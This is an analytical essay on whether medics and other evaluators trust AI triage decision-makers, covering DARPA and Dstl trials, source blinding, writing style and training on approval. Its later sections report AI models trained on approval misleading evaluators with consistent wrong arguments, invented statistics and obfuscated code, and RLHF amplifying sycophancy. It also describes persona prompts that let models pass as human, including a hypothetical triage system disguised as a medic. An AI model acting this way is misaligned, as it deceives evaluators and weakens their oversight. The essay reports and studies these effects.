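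McVay and colleagues found that in triage, steered systems matched their targets significantly better than the baseline did on all four attributes. The same was true when the targets were real participants' four-attribute profiles.

### What the medics trusted

Cohn and colleagues did not find the link between alignment and trust in their first test, which had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. They measured two priorities, saving as many lives as possible and preserving patients' quality of life, and alignment did not significantly predict trust for either.

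For their next test, the researchers shortened the scenarios, showed an estimate of how severe each casualty's injuries were, and changed how they built the profiles. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation when the priority was saving lives, but the results for quality of life were still weak. After the researchers rescored the answers with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both priorities.

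The new scoring may well be better, but trying another method after a disappointing result gives researchers an extra chance of finding what they hoped for. These researchers also changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. If the injury estimates made the difference, that would be a concern, because a medic in the field may not have them.

McVay and colleagues provide stronger evidence, using a separate group and different attributes. They recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. The table compares these results with DARPA's original targets.

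| Measure | First-phase target | Second-phase target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants choose the aligned AI over the baseline AI | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Correlation between alignment and trust ratings | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.22 to 0.23 |

The text of DARPA's call gives the second-phase target for delegation as 80% in one place, but its table and Kitware's later accounts give 85%. The result meets the higher target. If each of the 64 participants made one delegation choice, the true rate could still be from about 74% to 91%.

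The result for trust ratings is much weaker. McVay and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23, which is below the first-phase target. This appears to be an ordinary correlation, whereas DARPA planned to use an intraclass correlation, which would normally be no higher because differences in scale also lower it. A correlation of 0.23 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. If both measures were normally distributed, the better aligned of two randomly chosen decision-makers would receive the higher trust rating only about 57% of the time.

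Noisy measurement may explain some of this weakness. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario, many more than they used. If half the variation in McVay and colleagues' alignment scores were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.33, which would still account for only 11% of the variation in trust.

Forced choices are bound to look more decisive than ratings. Each medic compares two systems directly, so it doesn't matter if some medics give everyone high marks and others low ones. A faint preference also counts as much as a strong one. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* notes that different measures of trust often disagree, so a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on another.

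DARPA's 85% target is for how often professionals prefer an aligned algorithm to a baseline one. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes it as a target for the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, up from 60%. Preferring the aligned algorithm doesn't imply willingness to delegate, since a medic who would never let any AI treat a casualty could still choose the aligned one every time.

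The same relationship appears in the title of *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, which was published online in October 2025 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* and also concerns decisions such as triage. The direction of the effect now seems fairly well supported, but the effect is modest and does not yet show how the AI compares with a human.

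### The missing comparison with a human

DARPA's original 2022 design included that comparison, which is the part that would test equal trust. The blinded medics would also see decisions by an experienced human triage professional, so that researchers could learn whether the medics preferred the human or the algorithm.

The programme does not appear to have published a result for the human professional. McVay and colleagues list an aligned AI, a baseline AI and a misaligned AI in their trust experiment. The decision-makers that Cohn and colleagues built and scored were also AI systems.

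The published 85% preference for the aligned AI over the baseline is compatible with medics strongly preferring a human colleague to the aligned AI. An 85% preference corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1. If medics preferred the human to the aligned AI by the same odds, then in a simple model where the odds multiply, they would choose the human over the baseline 97% of the time and still choose the aligned AI over the baseline 85% of the time.

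Researchers could test whether medics trust the aligned AI as much as a human expert by asking them to choose between the two. If medics had no preference, the study would need about 620 independent choices for an 80% chance of showing that they chose the AI at least 45% of the time. With 64 participants, each would have to make about ten choices, and more if each person's answers resemble one another and so aren't independent.

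The study would also be fairer if it included a human expert whose priorities were as close to the evaluator's as the AI's were. In the thief case, an AI tuned to each evaluator would agree with that evaluator every time, while a randomly chosen colleague would agree only 52% of the time. Evaluators could easily prefer the AI even if it were no better at medicine. If medics trusted the AI as much as the matched expert, its success could not come from tuning alone.

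### The British trials

In October 2025, researchers from Dstl used the American methods with British participants at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. They measured the participants' merit focus, affiliation focus, and concern for the quality and quantity of life, first with desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The participants then reviewed decisions by an AI that imitated a lead medic whose priorities were either close to or far from their own.

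The participants decided whether they trusted this "medic" enough to delegate, and learned only after the exercise that they had been judging an AI. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

Source blinding removes prejudice against machines, but people who think they are judging a medic may also assume that the medic has had training and will notice anything unexpected. Their willingness to delegate could depend partly on those assumptions, which nobody has shown to be true of the AI. The experiment therefore measures whether people would trust a medic who decided this way, and an army would still need to ask the same people whether they would trust the machine.

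### Trust in people like oneself

The medics' preference for decision-makers like themselves may depend little on medical expertise. For another study from the programme, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 civilians without medical training from Reddit and an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They made triage choices, then rated artificial decision-makers that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case.

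Participants put more trust in decision-makers whose choices matched their own. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. The correlation was 0.15 for the Reddit group and 0.22 for the smaller group, close to the figures for military medics. The designs differ too much for a precise comparison, but participants who could not tell good triage from bad showed much the same pattern as medics, who could. Evaluators' trust in a similar decision-maker is therefore weak evidence that the decision-maker is competent.

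Trust was somewhat lower when participants saw no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the decision. Their statistical model does not support this, because the interaction between agreement and explanations was not significant. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it.

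Clinicians outside the programme also check AI against their own judgment. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, one participant saw no reason to distrust the model because "everything fits with my own clinical judgment". This check is sensible when the clinician is usually right, but it misses mistakes that the clinician and the AI share, as in the earlier example of medics who rely too much on blood pressure.

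People can normally correct misplaced trust in an AI by seeing how its decisions turn out, though they may do so slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they believed an AI would be accurate, but changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. In the Moment's participants had even less evidence to learn from, because they saw the AI's decisions but no consequences for real patients.

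*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on an agent's accuracy and the actions available to it, as well as its values. Suppose a commander must delegate 100 decisions. Twenty depend on values and the other 80 on reading the facts correctly. System A matches the commander on 19 of the 20 but gets 16 of the 80 wrong. System B matches on 10 of the 20 but gets 2 of the 80 wrong. The commander would endorse 83 of System A's decisions and 88 of System B's, but System A would score much higher on a test that used only the 20 value-based decisions.

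McVay and colleagues describe the programme's goal as "AI beyond competence", which implies that someone should establish competence separately. DARPA also asked a policy team to draft a certification model for triage algorithms. The programme's designers therefore did not treat willingness to delegate as the only requirement, and the 85% figure is not evidence that the other requirements were met.

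Kitware's extension of the work to cybersecurity could help to test whether the systems people choose to delegate to are also the ones that defend a network best. In a simulated attack, researchers can see whether an AI kept the network running, even if experts disagree about how much disruption a defence is worth.

### When matching one person is the aim

Many people would not want a machine to copy some of the four attributes. A medic with a high affiliation focus may trust an AI because it puts the medic's own unit first. Dstl describes cases in which casualties have comparable injuries, so affiliation only breaks a tie. The preference is harder to defend if the injuries differ. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment.

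A delegation experiment would not reveal the problem. A medic who favours their own unit would choose an AI that does the same, an impartial medic would choose an impartial AI, and both choices would count equally towards the 85%. The wounded soldier from another unit, who has the most to lose, would have no say. Cohn and colleagues similarly warn that an AI matched to a medic who highly values quality of life might give people with severe disabilities lower priority.

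A good reply to this objection is that when several decisions are defensible, someone has to choose among them, and it is reasonable for that to be the person who will answer for the decision. DARPA's example is a colonel, trained as a trauma surgeon, who runs a combat support hospital. If the colonel would treat the bystander first and is responsible for the hospital's decisions, an AI that treats the thief first has replaced the colonel's judgement with its developer's. In that setting, the colonel should want the AI's decisions to be similar to the colonel's own, just as a chief surgeon expects junior staff to follow the department's policy.

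The reply works only within limits set by someone other than the colonel. Cohn and colleagues recommend that personalised systems add to official doctrine without overriding it. For example, an army could forbid commanders to favour their own unit, but let them decide how to weigh a small difference in urgency against the chance of finding more casualties. The delegation experiment could then test whether the AI followed the commander within those limits, and other tests could check the limits themselves.

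It also applies less well to DARPA's other example, in which soldiers with little medical training use an AI modelled on a group of highly experienced medics. The AI is valuable here because it will sometimes decide differently from its user. If inexperienced soldiers trust an AI whose choices resemble their own, as the civilians in Smith and colleagues' study tended to, they may trust this one least when it disagrees with them, which is when its expertise would help.

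Even in the colonel's hospital, the result would apply only to that colonel and that system. Another colonel might trust the same AI much less, and its decisions might be distinguishable from those of most other surgeons. When a new commander arrived, the hospital would have to reconfigure the system and repeat the test.

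## How beliefs about the source bias evaluators

The British participants who learned only afterwards that their "medic" was an AI might have answered differently if they had known from the start. Researchers hide the source because people often judge the same decision more harshly when they think a machine made it. But evaluators who aren't told the source still guess, and their guesses can correlate closely with which decisions they accept.

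### A moral Turing test with paid guesses

For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers from 30 people and two language models to 60 scenarios. Some scenarios were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The hardest were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification.

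Another 153 people, mostly in Britain, then read about 45 answers each, roughly half of them from a model. They said whether they agreed with each answer's verdict and justification, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, earning a small bonus for every correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time in the set with the older model and 71% in the set with the newer one. By the earlier formula for the best possible judge, the total variation distance between the human and AI answers was at least 0.28 in the first set and 0.42 in the second.

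Both models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, which is several generations old, so those percentages don't show how easily people would recognise a current system. The experiment is still useful as evidence about evaluators.

Garcia and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more with answers actually written by humans on everyday choices and more with those written by the AI on personal dilemmas, with no significant difference on impersonal dilemmas. When the researchers instead grouped the same answers by who the evaluator thought had written them, evaluators agreed less with supposed AI answers in all three kinds of scenario.

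These results can both be true, as an example with invented figures for 200 answers to personal dilemmas shows. Evaluators identify the source 70% of the time, and each cell gives the number of answers they agree with.

| | Believed human | Believed AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 50 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 62 of 100 |
| Written by an AI | 27 of 30 | 45 of 70 | 72 of 100 |
| Total | 77 of 100 | 57 of 100 | |

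The evaluators prefer the AI's answers to the human ones by ten points, but they prefer answers they believe are human to answers they believe are AI-generated by twenty. They like many of the AI's answers and think a person wrote the best of them.

In the real data on personal dilemmas, this pattern appears only when the two sets are combined. The preference for AI answers was significant only with the newer model, and the penalty for answers believed to be from AI was significant only with the older one.

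Garcia and colleagues attribute the penalty to evaluators favouring humans, as their own group, over AI. They expect it to persist with newer models because it depends more on the evaluators than on the AI. But they did not assign beliefs about the source. Each evaluator guessed the source and judged the answer after reading the same text, so disagreement with the answer may have caused the belief that AI wrote it. For example, someone who found a justification callous may have concluded that it came from a machine.

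### When clinicians guess

The same problem affects *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), a study with expert evaluators. GPT-4 answered six readers' letters about mental health from a Swedish newspaper, which had published its own experts' answers to them. Forty-three clinicians, nearly all psychologists, rated answers from both sources without knowing which ones GPT-4 had written.

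The clinicians identified the source 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Even if their judgements of the 208 answers were independent, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 51%. GPT-4 would therefore fail the earlier equivalence test, which required the interval to lie between 45% and 55%.

On a five-point scale for emotional empathy, the clinicians gave GPT-4's answers an average of 3.45 and the experts' answers 3.05. When Franke Föyen and colleagues grouped the same ratings by who the clinicians thought had written each answer, the answers attributed to experts averaged 4.12 and those attributed to AI averaged 2.42. This difference was about four times as large as the one between the true sources, and it favored the experts instead of GPT-4.

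A simple explanation is that the clinicians expected experts to write better answers and guessed accordingly. If so, their accuracy would fall below 50% when the AI wrote better answers than the experts. Their accuracy of 45% fits this explanation but is too close to chance to support it. More generally, a guess of "human" may sometimes reflect only the evaluator's approval of the decision. In those cases, indistinguishability and equal trust are not separate measurements, even if evaluators answer a separate question about each.

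Evaluators' guesses about the source are not always related to their ratings. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants rated the credibility of health dialogues, all written by an AI. The average rating was 4.11 among those who recognised this and 4.18 among those who thought a human had written them. Whether an evaluator's guess matters may therefore depend on the task, and researchers can learn more by assigning the source labels themselves.

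### When researchers assign the label

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) paired 30 passages by the French novelist Raymond Queneau, each retelling the same story in a different style, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They asked 556 people which passage in a pair fitted the style better. One group saw the passages unlabeled, another saw them correctly labeled as human or AI, and a third saw the labels swapped.

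People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% when the label credited it to Queneau. The passages were the same in every group, so the labels must have caused the differences. But part of the effect may come from Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin also tested language models as judges, and tried neutral labels such as "Human-authored" only on them.

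Those models were more biased than the people. Swapping the labels changed the 13 models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for humans. A hospital that replaced its expert panel with AI judges would still have to hide the source from the judges.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar experiment on contested questions. They used dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column and compared the advice of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, with GPT-4's. They divided 642 people into three groups:

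| What participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma, before any advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources named | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources hidden | 53.7% |

The AI lost 6.9 points when the sources were named, close to the 7.5 points GPT-4 lost under true labels in the experiment with Queneau's stories. The larger rise after people saw the advice is harder to interpret because the groups answered different questions, which may account for some of the difference. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful.

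Neither experiment tested how labels affect experts. Meincke and colleagues recruited a panel of academics and clergy for a pilot study without telling them which advice came from the AI. The panel chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but was too small to rule out a clear preference in either direction.

Labels sometimes matter less than these results suggest. In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) had 140 people rate mental health advice from ChatGPT and from human professionals without knowing the source. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same messages with the sources named. Their ratings shifted towards the humans on authenticity, but not on professionalism or practicality. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was labelled as coming from a nurse instead of an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive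 mattered more.

Hiding the source would therefore do little for an AI whose correction of a mistaken habit seems wrong to evaluators at first.

### Aversion and over-reliance among soldiers

People can misjudge automated advice in either direction. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice they should follow, and automation bias means following advice they should reject. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

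Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

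Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to how often the cadets changed their answers, but they changed them nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. An army should welcome that kind of label effect, because a record of testing is a better reason to trust an adviser than the fact that it is human.

The cadets also followed wrong advice from the AI less often than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, in 3.9% of rounds compared with 9.0%. The public had more reason to rely on an adviser, since they had identified only 52% of aircraft correctly in practice, close to chance, while the cadets had identified 77%. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets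 in 2025.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than over-reliance. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes a narrower selection. The cadets each played five of the easier rounds used in this analysis and had an AI adviser in 44% of rounds. That makes about 520 easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the analysis covers 516. If rounds with agreement are included, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms.

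The comparison group came from an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Kahn and colleagues liken its results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. A panel's trust in AI may therefore depend partly on how much its members know about AI, as well as on how much they know about medicine or aircraft.

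A larger military experiment did find aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

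This is aversion only in the sense that evaluators treated the sources differently. Strikes that may kill many civilians are contested decisions, so nobody can say the higher approval rate was correct. The effect of extra detail suggests that labels matter most when evaluators have little other information, so a panel that sees only a verdict may be more open to bias than one that also sees the facts behind it.

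### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People trust human experts partly because they overestimate how well they understand the way those experts make decisions. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read about either a human expert or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in a scan, or choosing a job candidate from a video interview. They said they understood the human's process better in all three cases.

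Bonezzi and colleagues then asked another group to explain how the human or the algorithm would reach the decision. Trying to explain it lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, more so for the human than for the algorithm, and in some cases the gap between the two vanished. People had apparently assumed that a radiologist thinks much as they do. When the researchers asked them to consider how they differed from the radiologist, they became less confident that they understood the radiologist, but no less confident that they understood the algorithm.

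These experiments support the licensing argument's premise that nobody inspects how human experts reach their verdicts. They also suggest a reason for source blinding, since evaluators who see a human label give credit for a process they only think they understand. But blinding may not remove this illusion, because evaluators who mistake an AI's unlabelled plan for a colleague's may assume a colleague's reasoning produced it.

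Young adds that people may have better grounds for trusting a judge or doctor than an algorithm, because the judge or doctor has spent years in a competitive profession. The algorithm's equivalent would be a record of good decisions.

### What blinding can and cannot remove

Source blinding prevents evaluators from penalising an AI because of its label, but it works fully only if they cannot guess the source. Suppose that believing a decision came from an AI makes evaluators ten percentage points less likely to accept it, whatever its quality. If they guess at random, half the AI's decisions and half the experts' decisions are penalised, so the comparison stays fair. If they guess correctly 71% of the time, 71% of the AI's decisions are penalised but only 29% of the experts'. The AI then scores 4.2 points lower for equally good decisions, which is most of a five-point margin.

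Researchers who care only about whether evaluators trust AI and human decisions equally still have a reason to ask them to guess the source of each decision. Accuracy near chance is good evidence that the blinding worked, though it is weak evidence that the AI is safe. Evaluators should record whether they accept a decision before anyone asks them about its source, so that the question does not prompt them to look for signs of a machine.

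Researchers cannot correct for failed blinding by comparing only decisions that evaluators attributed to the same source. If some evaluators guessed "AI" because they had spotted a real flaw, that comparison would hide the flaw. Randomly assigning the source labels avoids this problem but requires deceiving some participants.

Even when evaluators cannot tell who wrote an answer, they bring their profession's habits to judging it. In a study described by Stanford University (2026), law professors assessed answers that either an AI or other professors had written to legal questions. The researchers matched the answers for length and structure. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of their peers' answers. One of the researchers, Sarath Sanga, said the aim was to see whether AI could meet the "latent professional standard" by which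 lawyers judge one another's arguments.

That is strong evidence that the AI met the standard, and there may be nothing better to measure in a field where two opposing arguments can both be good. But hiding the authors' names cannot reveal a flaw in the standard itself, such as a kind of argument that law professors as a group overvalue.

### When users know that they face an AI

Most people who use a deployed system will know that it is an AI, if only because the law may require disclosure. The experiments on advice and on literary style suggest that this knowledge could lower acceptance by about seven points, or hardly at all. People who don't use the system themselves may also react to its use. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors as less competent and less trustworthy when a description mentioned that they used AI, even for administration.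 A blinded evaluation by colleagues would not predict that reaction.

One answer is that the test should still use blinded trust, because it should measure the decisions and not the public's feelings about machines. This argument is persuasive when evaluators can see everything relevant in the decision itself. If two treatment plans are identical and the patient's record is complete, it should not matter who wrote them.

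The case for blinding is weaker when evaluators cannot check everything, because the source is then evidence of whether a plan is sound. Suppose a panel sees 100 unusual plans from specialists, of which 80 are sound because the specialist noticed something at the bedside, and 100 unusual plans from an AI, of which 50 are sound. If evaluators cannot tell which plans are sound and do not know the source, they should give each plan a 65% chance of being sound. If they know the source, they should give a specialist's plan an 80% chance and the AI's a 50% chance. Blinding would make the two sources look equally trustworthy, even though evaluators would be right to trust the AI's plans less.

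Knowing the source can also change how carefully people read. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) suggests that an AI label may make people scrutinize advice more, and that designers should try to keep this benefit while reducing unfair discounting of good advice. If clinicians check a plan more closely when they know an AI wrote it, a blinded test leaves out a safeguard that would exist in practice.

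Meincke and colleagues raise the opposite possibility that organisations could let users consider an AI's reasoning before telling them its source. They acknowledge that this raises questions about manipulation. Withholding the source at first would be easier to defend in a test. Evaluators could judge a decision without a label, then learn the source and say whether they wanted to change their answer and why. If an evaluator reread a treatment plan and found that it overlooked a drug allergy, the developers would have an error to fix. An evaluator who wanted to change their answer but could give no reason would probably be reacting to the label.

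How much people trust a system on average may matter less than whether they trust it when it is right. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions, 80 of them sound and 20 unsafe. One group of clinicians accepts 70 of the sound decisions and 2 of the unsafe ones, while another accepts 60 and 12. Both groups accept 72 decisions, so they would score the same on a test of equal trust, but the second group accepts six times as many unsafe decisions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) examines whether trust and acceptance follow the quality of the advice, using a pilot study in which 68 nurses and doctors accepted or rejected AI recommendations in 21 cases.

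Trust also changes with use. Clinicians may check an AI's advice carefully in the first week and accept it automatically by the tenth, or see so many false alarms that they begin to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose introducing the algorithm to different people at different times and withdrawing it from some. Researchers could then compare new users with experienced ones, and see whether people who have come to rely on the algorithm make worse decisions without it.

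The right measure therefore depends on the system's role. If an AI advises a medic, who can accept or reject each recommendation, the army needs to know how medics respond when they know the source and have used the system for months. If the AI acts alone, no medic can reject a bad decision before it affects the casualty. A blinded comparison is then the fairer way to have experts judge its decisions, but the commander who authorises the system should know that it is an AI and consider all that this implies, including how it was tested and how it tends to fail.

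## Passing the test through style

Evaluators who aren't told who made a decision can still see how it is written. A medic's note may be short and full of abbreviations, while an AI's note on the same casualty has complete sentences and a reason for every step. These differences in style can affect whether evaluators trust a decision and whether they recognise its source, even when the treatment is the same.

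### Trusted and recognised

In the moral Turing test mentioned earlier, Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, were or were not wrong. They paired the best student answer about each act with GPT-4's first answer. They analysed responses from 286 of the 299 American adults who then took part.

Participants first compared the answers in each pair without knowing that a machine had written any of them. On average, they rated GPT-4 more trustworthy than the student in about 1.5 more of the ten pairs than the reverse, and more intelligent in about 3 more. They found neither source more compassionate. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked which one. Participants chose correctly about 71% of the time, and 80% of them did so in more than half the pairs.

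With these evaluators, GPT-4 would pass a test of equal trust but fail a test of indistinguishability. Prejudice about AI is unlikely to explain the trust ratings, because only seven participants suggested a machine when the researchers asked who had written the answers, before mentioning a computer.

The word choice and length of GPT-4's answers may have both raised trust and revealed that a computer wrote them. About 70% of participants said afterwards that the answers differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues had limited GPT-4 to 600 characters and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", but its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. Participants gave these reasons after learning about the computer, so they may not have relied on them when judging the answers.

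It is hard to say whether such features are style or substance. Both answers about the robbery condemned the robber. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working person, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and autonomy and a cycle of addiction. If readers preferred GPT-4's answer because it gave better reasons, then its quality may have helped them identify it. If they preferred it because it sounded educated, the extra trust was not justified.

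*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2025, attributes the preference to style. One could test that explanation by writing each set of reasons in both styles. The invented figures below show how many of 100 readers might trust each version.

| | Written in the student's style | Written in the AI's style |
|---|---|---|
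| The student's reasons | 50 | 62 |
| The AI's reasons | 52 | 64 |

The AI's original answer beats the student's original answer by 14 points, 12 from style and only 2 from the reasons. Comparing just the two originals could not separate these effects.

Undergraduates are also easier to outperform than experts. Scientific American describes a preprint by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues in which 900 people compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah's newspaper column and rated the model's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Appiah is a professional philosopher, so the students' inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although his column also differs from a chatbot's reply in style.

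Some of what looks like AI style is also what teachers recommend. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared arguments by people and by three language models on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models' arguments were closer to textbook standards, being cogent, justified and respectful, but their vocabulary was less varied. A simple classifier could use these differences to detect the models' comments very effectively. An evaluator is still right to reward a justified argument, even if the justification is also a clue that a machine wrote it.

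Training may lead people to trust a model's answers more while making those answers easier to tell from a person's. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) found that models' grammar and rhetoric differed more from people's after developers had tuned the models to follow instructions. Developers do this to make models more useful, which could also make their answers more welcome.

### The same model with a different persona

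Changing a model's instructions can also make it harder to recognise without making it more capable. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants exchange messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the participant that it was human. In some conversations, they also told the model to write like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

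| System | Chosen as the human without the persona | Chosen as the human with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 56% |

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without the persona, but it succeeded twice as often with it. The persona may have changed more than tone, since a model playing a young person can also pretend not to know things. Participants most often explained their choices by linguistic style, such as a typing error. One participant chose a witness partly because the witness had made a mistake, which suggests that an error can help a machine pass, as with the wrong sum in Turing's example.

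Jones and Bergen count both models with the persona as having passed, because participants did not choose them as the human significantly less often than the real people. GPT-4.5 fails the criterion stated earlier, because participants identified the human only 27% of the time, far below chance. Participants chose Llama as the human 56% of the time, but this result is inconclusive at best because it combines 45% among undergraduates with 65% among people recruited online.

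A developer could use the same method in triage by telling a system to write in a medic's abbreviations and leave out precautions a busy medic would not bother to mention. This would make the system harder to identify as an AI without helping its patients.

### Training on approval

Ordinary training can make a model persuasive even if nobody instructs it to be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use this score as a measure of quality, although it actually measures people's approval.

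*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when approval and correctness differ. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program.

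| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

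The outputs were barely more correct after training. Evaluators did not put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model.

The trained model defended its wrong answers better. Before training, it might start by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other, which readers noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics, which one evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators had trouble reading, so they relied on a few tests of their own. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

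These were small models, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The result is still relevant to current systems because the problem was that evaluators' approval differed from correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled evaluators far less often. That remedy requires a ground truth, which contested decisions lack.

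Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small bias among raters can become a large one in a model. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In a simplified account of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's predicted reward and β is how strongly the training favours high rewards.

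Suppose a medical model corrects a doctor's mistaken belief half the time and agrees with it the other half. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. In the standard model of such comparisons, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. If all agreeing answers receive one reward and all correcting answers receive another, training changes the model as follows.

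| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A preference of five points, small enough to fit within the margins discussed earlier, can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If only 1% of its answers agreed with the mistake at first, training with a strength of 10 would raise this to about 7%. Training also amplifies good preferences, so if raters reliably prefer accurate corrections, those become more common. Shapira and colleagues found rewards that favoured agreement for a substantial share of the prompts they tested.

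### Why people reward agreement

Real users reward agreement, according to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

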